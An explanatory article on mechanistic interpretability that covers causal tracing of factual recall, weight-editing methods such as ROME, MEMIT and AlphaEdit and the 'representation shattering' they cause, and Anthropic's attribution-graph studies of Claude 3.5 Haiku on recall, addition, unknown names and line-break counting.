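Their second test suggests the opposite. They restored the subject's state but, in the layers where the effect of attention or the MLP was most concentrated, held that component's output at its corrupted value. The table shows how much of the tracing effect this removed.

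| Model | Attention held | MLP held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the MLP layers mattered most in every model, and attention mattered less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer. They prefer a third test, which sets the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counts how many of the model's top 50 predictions relate to the subject. Removing early attention markedly reduced this count in most Qwen models.

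That drop shows that Qwen needs early attention, but not that facts are stored there. The last token of a name gets information about the tokens before it only through attention. Without that information, an MLP layer at "le" can't identify the name as "Space Needle" or retrieve facts about it. This could also explain Venkatesh's finding that factual recall in the larger Qwen2.5 models depends on attention in layer 0. Choe and colleagues raise the way models split names into tokens as a possible cause of the differences.

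Model family also doesn't reliably predict the results. GPT-2 Large showed a clear effect of early attention, unlike GPT-2 XL, which has the same basic design. Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in the third test, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Qwen gave inconsistent results. The role of MLP layers at the subject's last token therefore holds across models more consistently than any precise division of roles between MLP layers and attention.

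Part of the same outline holds in Mamba, which has neither attention nor separate MLP layers. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version, Sharma and colleagues found that up to layer 46, restoring a state helped only at the subject's last token. After that, restoring the state at the end of the prompt brought back the full answer. This shift was sharper than in a Pythia model of the same size. The effect at the subject's token did not depend on a single type of component, since blocking any of the three internal routes they tested reduced it.

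### From one edit to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time. In 2022, Meng, Sharma and colleagues extended it to large batches of facts with MEMIT (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*). Chughtai and colleagues describe MEMIT as scaling the method to 10,000 facts.

ROME forces one key to return exactly the new value. MEMIT looks for the matrix with the smallest total error on the old facts and the new ones together. If $K_e$ holds the keys of the edited facts, $V_e$ their new values and *C* the same summary of stored keys as before, the answer is

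$$W' = W + (V_e - W K_e)\,K_e^{\top}\,(C + K_e K_e^{\top})^{-1}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the values the editor wants and the values the layer now returns. The last term makes a change smaller where it would disturb many stored keys. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ROME made the key (1, 0) return (0, 2) instead of (1, 0). This formula makes it return (0.5, 1), halfway between the two. MEMIT makes each edit less precise but does less damage, and it spreads the edits over several layers so that no single matrix changes as much.

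AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives stored facts stricter protection. It multiplies the proposed change Δ by a matrix *P* that removes every direction the stored keys use. Then $PK = 0$, and so

$$(W + \Delta P)K = WK$$

In theory, the stored keys produce exactly the same outputs after an edit as before. In a real model, they use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats the directions they use least as unused, which makes the protection only approximate. The protection also covers only the keys in the sample of text used to estimate them.

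### Consequences that don't follow from an edit

These formulas don't specify which other answers should change. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should also put it in France. Other cases are less clear. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers an edit that makes Reggie Miller the most valuable player of the 1998 basketball season instead of Michael Jordan. It is unclear whether the model should then infer that Miller played for Chicago.

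Cohen and colleagues studied such ripple effects in 2023. Nishi and colleagues summarise the result as showing that an edit often leaves a model with an incoherent picture of the world. The enrich-and-extract account suggests that this happens because ROME searches for a value that makes the model output "Paris" when asked for the city. A head that reads the building's country from the same vector may rely on a different direction, which would still encode the United States. An edit could still change some related facts, because Chughtai and colleagues found a head in Pythia that extracts several facts about countries at once, including currencies and cities.

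Nishi and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which editing made models worse at reasoning and at recalling unrelated facts. In real language models, this damage appears most consistently after many successive edits. Passing CounterFact's tests after a single edit is therefore weak evidence that a model will still work well after hundreds of edits.

### Broken circles

To find out why editing does wider damage, Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on invented facts. They arranged 2,048 entities in three circular orders and defined relations such as "two steps clockwise on the first circle". After training, the network recalled 94 to 99% of the facts, depending on the circle, and its activations for the entities formed a ring. It could also infer relations that the training data did not state directly.

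They then used ROME to move one entity's neighbour by one to four steps. The accuracy figures below are for facts on a circle that the editing method was explicitly meant to protect.

| Distance of the edit | Fall in accuracy | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.9 points | 1.8 |
| 2 steps | 66.7 points | 20.8 |
| 3 steps | 75.5 points | 25.3 |
| 4 steps | 75.4 points | 27.3 |

Distortion compares the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit. If $D_0$ and $D$ are the tables of those distances, it equals

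$$\frac{\lVert D - D_0\rVert}{\lVert D_0\rVert}$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means that the changes are as large, overall, as the original distances. The larger edits destroyed the ring, which the team calls representation shattering. Even edits that corrected facts the network had learned wrongly cost about 22 points of accuracy on average. MEMIT, AlphaEdit and a further method also caused more distortion as the distance of the edit grew.

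The size of the damage doesn't carry over directly to language models. ROME edits to GPT-2 XL did little harm to neighbouring subjects on CounterFact, and a two-layer network has far less capacity to absorb a change. Nishi and colleagues therefore ran a similar test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the calendar, such as that August comes eight months after January, with answers wrong by one, two or three months. They then tested the model on exam questions where it wrote out its reasoning, which is closer to normal use than choosing between two answers. The larger the error in the inserted statements, the worse the model did on the exam and the more distorted its ring of months became.

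The parallel suggests that the broken ring caused the poorer reasoning, but doesn't prove it. Feucht and colleagues found that a closely related Llama model doesn't use its circle of months for calendar arithmetic. Edits that introduce larger errors may simply change the weights more, damaging the ring and the reasoning separately. A useful control would be to change the weights by the same amount while leaving the ring intact.

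Nishi and colleagues suggest that locating a fact and then editing it may need fundamental rethinking as an approach. The alternatives they list include training the model further on synthetic documents and retrieval, in which software looks up current information and adds it to the prompt. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so nobody needs to know where the model stores a fact, but it works only if the model follows the prompt when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

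## What tracing inside a production model found

Most of the circuits described so far come from models whose weights anyone can download. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model whose weights it keeps private. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to behaviours such as recalling a capital city, adding two numbers and declining to answer. While the GPT-2 studies mostly started with a task and looked for the attention heads it needed, Anthropic's team started with a single prompt and looked for the concepts that became active inside Haiku as it produced its answer.

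### A stand-in for the MLP layers

A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a diagram of neurons hard to read. The team therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate Haiku's MLP layers with units that respond to something more specific. These units are its features. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

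$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} D^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the imitated output of MLP layer ℓ, $a^{\ell'}$ lists each feature's activation at layer ℓ′, and the matrix *D* holds what those features add to that output. Training rewards close imitation and penalises having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at an average token. Researchers labelled the features mainly by reading the texts that activated them.

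The imitation is far from perfect, with a normalised error of about 22%. In a smaller 18-layer research model, the team ran a transcoder in place of the MLP layers and got the original model's next token on only about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. For each prompt they want to explain, they therefore make some corrections before drawing anything:

1. They add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the gap between the real MLP output and the imitation. The stand-in then reproduces Haiku's output exactly on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms.
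2. They hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the real run, along with the rescaling between layers. A feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its activity times a fixed weight.
3. They draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs, and its arrows carry the direct effects. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
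4. They prune the graph, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and costs about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group related features by hand, for example all those that concern Texas.
5. They suppress or boost a group of features in Haiku itself and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

The stand-in's output matches Haiku's exactly because of the error terms, so the match doesn't show that the two work the same way. Evidence for that has to come from the interventions. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running the interventions, which reduces the risk of fitting the explanation to the results. But they typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect, and they held attention fixed during the interventions too. The procedure also forces features in the earlier layers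 to respond as the graph predicts, so some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions is automatic. They therefore give most weight to changes in Haiku's answer.

### From Dallas to Austin by two routes

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work out the state first, or it could have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow such a sentence. In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to raise the score of "Austin".

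Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features instead made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The team then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps also worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention. This is better evidence of an intermediate step than a successful ROME edit would be, because the "California" features came from another prompt and nobody had optimised them to produce "Sacramento".

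The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, so there is a shortcut alongside the two-step route. The swap shows that the "Texas" step can determine the answer if the intervention is strong enough, but not how much each route contributes without intervention.

The team found parallel routes in almost every prompt it examined. In the 18-layer model, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" activates one group of features that promotes sports in general and another that promotes basketball. Suppressing either group substantially lowered the score of "basketball" but affected the other group much less. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda had found that partial answers add up in the same way in a Pythia model. Neither study explains how a model retrieves facts about a person from their name. In the 18-layer model, the features active on Jordan's name included some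 for other celebrities and some that also respond to unrelated text.

Haiku also has late features that become active just before a likely word and lower its score, including one for "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, and Wang's team made the same guess about the attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's score. The two are similar only in their effect, since Haiku's features stand in for MLP layers, not attention heads.

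### Adding 36 and 59

On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", one path in Haiku's graph estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit. The first combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and supports answers near 92. The second contains a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it supports answers ending in 5, so together the two paths favour 95.

The toy network's clock algorithm would find the last digit of 6 + 9 by adding angles. On a clock face with ten positions, 6 is at 0.6 of a turn and 9 is at 0.9, so they add up to 1.5 turns, which is the position of 5. The same multiplication of waves works for every pair of digits. Haiku instead appears to use separate features for separate pairs, so 7 + 8 also leads to answers ending in 5, but through a different feature. A complete table would need 55 entries, ignoring order.

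| | Clock algorithm in the toy network | Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the inputs | Angles on several circles | Last digits, exact numbers and approximate sizes |
| Combining them | One formula for all pairs | A separate feature for each pair of digits or ranges |
| Wrapping round | The whole sum, at 113 | The last-digit path, at 10 |
| Choosing the answer | Adds waves that all peak at the right answer | Combines "ends in 5" with "near 92" |

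The interventions mostly separated the two paths. Suppressing the features for the final 6 left the estimate of size largely intact but disrupted the last digit. Haiku confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

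They also give a mathematical reason for the lookup features, the same constraint that applied to first names and surnames in Google DeepMind's study of athletes. A feature that adds up contributions from the two numbers and responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the lookup features provide the intermediate step.

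Haiku's neurons face this constraint too, but a group of neurons can jointly approximate a multiplication, as the toy network's MLP layer does. A transcoder might break such a joint operation into many small lookup features. The graph is therefore consistent with an underlying circular representation of numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues say their features show essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock-like method that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for GPT-J. They also found features that waves don't describe well, such as one for numbers beginning with 95. On this evidence, Haiku uses many narrow rules, as Nikankin and colleagues found in open models, but the rules feed into one another in sequence. We can't tell from the graph whether the clock algorithm better describes how they work together.

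The same lookup feature is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995. The publication year is the volume number plus the year before the first volume. Those numbers end in 6 and 9, so their sum ends in 5. When the team replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Tests of Llama on calendar questions gave similar evidence that different tasks share addition circuitry.

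When asked how it had added the numbers, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but its graph showed the two parallel paths again. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence about its circuits.

### Recognising a name without having the answer

The factual-recall studies mostly used facts that the model completed correctly. Lindsey and colleagues also studied questions the model can't answer. When asked which sport the unknown "Michael Batkin" plays, Haiku responds that it can't find a record of him. In the graph, this reply comes from "can't answer" features, which features for the conversation format activate by default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features.

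Boosting the "known" features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

The team used this to explain a mistake Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. The familiar name probably switched off the default refusal even though Haiku couldn't supply a correct title.

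That one traced error doesn't show how many hallucinations arise this way. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and boosting the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so they had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find features that mattered because something had switched them off.

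### The three quarters of prompts that gave little insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases to publish. The examples establish that certain mechanisms exist in Haiku, but not how often Haiku uses them. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does on that prompt. The study also has no measure comparable to the name circuit's 87% faithfulness score, which covered a whole task.

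Some failures come from the transcoder. On a malware request containing scrambled words, almost every node on those words was an error term, so the team couldn't trace what had led Haiku to refuse. Features can also be too narrow. Twelve prompts all led Haiku to say "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping features by hand works around this problem but relies more on the researcher's judgement.

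The labels are uncertain too. From sample texts alone, the team first thought the feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5". They corrected the mistake by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no complete set of tests for a label like "harmful request".

Ameisen and colleagues also compared how the stand-in and the original model responded to the same disturbance. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so predictions about a feature's immediate effects are more reliable than predictions about a long chain of steps.

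The most serious limit for comparisons with GPT-2 small is that the graphs treat attention as fixed. A graph can show that a head moved information from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer but omits the whole induction mechanism. For "Mary and John", a graph could similarly show the name movers copying "Mary" while omitting the heads that direct their attention away from "John". On multiple-choice questions, the graph left out how the model finds the right letter, which is the step the Chinchilla study had tried to explain.

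### Explaining where a head attends

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. A head scores each earlier position by multiplying its query with that position's key. If sparse autoencoders express both positions as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j\, \left(f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

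Here $a_i$ and $f_i$ are the activity and direction of a feature at the current position, and $b_j$ and $g_j$ are the activity and direction of a feature at the earlier position. The matrix $W_{QK}$ comes from the head's weights. A large positive term means that this pair of features increases the head's attention to the earlier position, and a negative term means that the pair reduces it.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, one set of heads first carries information from "Aunt" to "Sally", marking "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. These are the two steps of an induction circuit, but the heads match on meaning as well as on the exact preceding token. The random-token test for induction heads would miss the matching on meaning. Kamath and colleagues left the effect of word positions for later work.

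When the team suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the heads' keys, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed. Other heads had apparently compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small, so self-repair seems to occur in a production model too.

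On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads attended more to positions with "correct answer" features. The team tested this by suppressing those features at the right option and adding them at wrong ones. Error terms hid most of how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct, so the explanation stops at about the same point as the one for Chinchilla.

The extension also found that Haiku can check answers in a different way from how it calculates them. For questions such as whether 18 + 5 = 23, some attention heads responded when the numbers fitted a pattern of steps of 5, and others when they didn't. Haiku didn't clearly compute 23 and then compare. The same heads distinguished yellow bananas from red ones, and changing their input on the banana question was enough to turn "Yes" into "No".

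The published examples don't trace the name circuit in Haiku, although Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work that applied a similar decomposition to the heads Wang's team had found by hand. The method also explains each position's attention score separately, even though positions compete for a head's attention. This matters for the name circuit because its decisive step in GPT-2 small pushes attention away from "John". Such inhibiting effects appear among the negative terms, but researchers still have to find them by inspection. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to break attention scores into readable parts and applies it to large language models.

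### Counting characters along a curve

Haiku does use something close to the toy network's geometry on a different counting task, predicting when a line will break in text with a fixed line width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how it does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one test prompt, the line width was 50 characters and the current line had reached 42. The next word, "aluminum.", needed ten more characters, including the space before it, so Haiku started a new line.

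Researchers averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a curve that resembles a helix, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Removing those dimensions at an early layer had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the pattern for 42 characters with the pattern for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line.

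To detect the end of a line, certain heads compare the current count *i* with the line width *k*. Suppose for simplicity that both lie on a single circle, at angles $\omega i$ and $\omega k$. The head's weights turn the count forward by a fixed angle $\omega\varepsilon$. Multiplying query and key then gives a score proportional to

$$\cos\big(\omega(i + \varepsilon - k)\big)$$

which peaks when *k* − *i* = *ε*, that is, when *ε* characters remain. The same head therefore works for any line width. Several heads use different values of *ε*, and their combined output shows more precisely how much space is left.

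This is closer to the clock algorithm than anything in Haiku's addition graph, because the heads compare numbers by rotating them. But the clock rotates one input by an angle that depends on the other, while these heads rotate the count by an angle set by their weights. The real curve is also more complicated than a single circle.

Ten transcoder-like features, each active over a range of counts, reproduced the curve well. So a set of separate features and a smooth curve can describe the same mechanism, which makes it more plausible that a similar geometry underlies the addition features. The team found the features through an attribution graph after making little progress with probes and patching, partly because they had trained the probes for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. The early Othello probes for black and white discs failed for a similar reason.

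Researchers outside Anthropic have tested part of this result. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) ran models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted 12 to 20% of the line breaks correctly. Pythia 410M predicted 64%, although it is much smaller than GPT-2 XL, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suspects the difference comes from the training data.

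| Model | Best layer for reading the count | Variance in the count that a linear probe explained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6 | 36% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 79% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 87% |

Most of the models had a smooth, ordered curve, but the count was easiest to read at later layers than it was in Haiku, where a probe explained 98.5% of the variance after an early layer. The evidence is also weaker, because T-Tech used probes without interventions and wrapped every line at 150 characters. The number of characters used and the number remaining therefore always add up to 150, and a probe can't show which of the two a model tracks. By contrast, Gurnee's team varied the line width and edited the activations. T-Tech's results confirm that the count is readable in the open models, but not that they use it as Haiku does.

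### Who can run these experiments

Anthropic's own researchers ran all the Haiku experiments, which required access to the model's internal activations that only Anthropic could grant. Outsiders can explore the published graphs, but they can't generate a graph for a new Haiku prompt, rerun an intervention, or check the estimate that the method succeeds a quarter of the time.

Researchers outside Anthropic can also trace circuits in models with public weights. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for this, which members of the company's fellowship programme built with the group Decode Research. The first models it supported included Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Users need a transcoder trained for their chosen model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on a single Nvidia H100 chip takes about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and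 about 3,800 hours for Gemma 2 9B, but users can skip this step if a ready-made transcoder is available. The library's PyPI page, *circuit-tracer*, offers a tutorial that repeats some of the Haiku findings on free cloud hardware.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, displays a Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have also used the site to publish replications and extensions. Anyone can now check whether a small open model takes the step through Texas. If one does, that would support the method and suggest that the mechanism is common, but it wouldn't be an independent test of Haiku.
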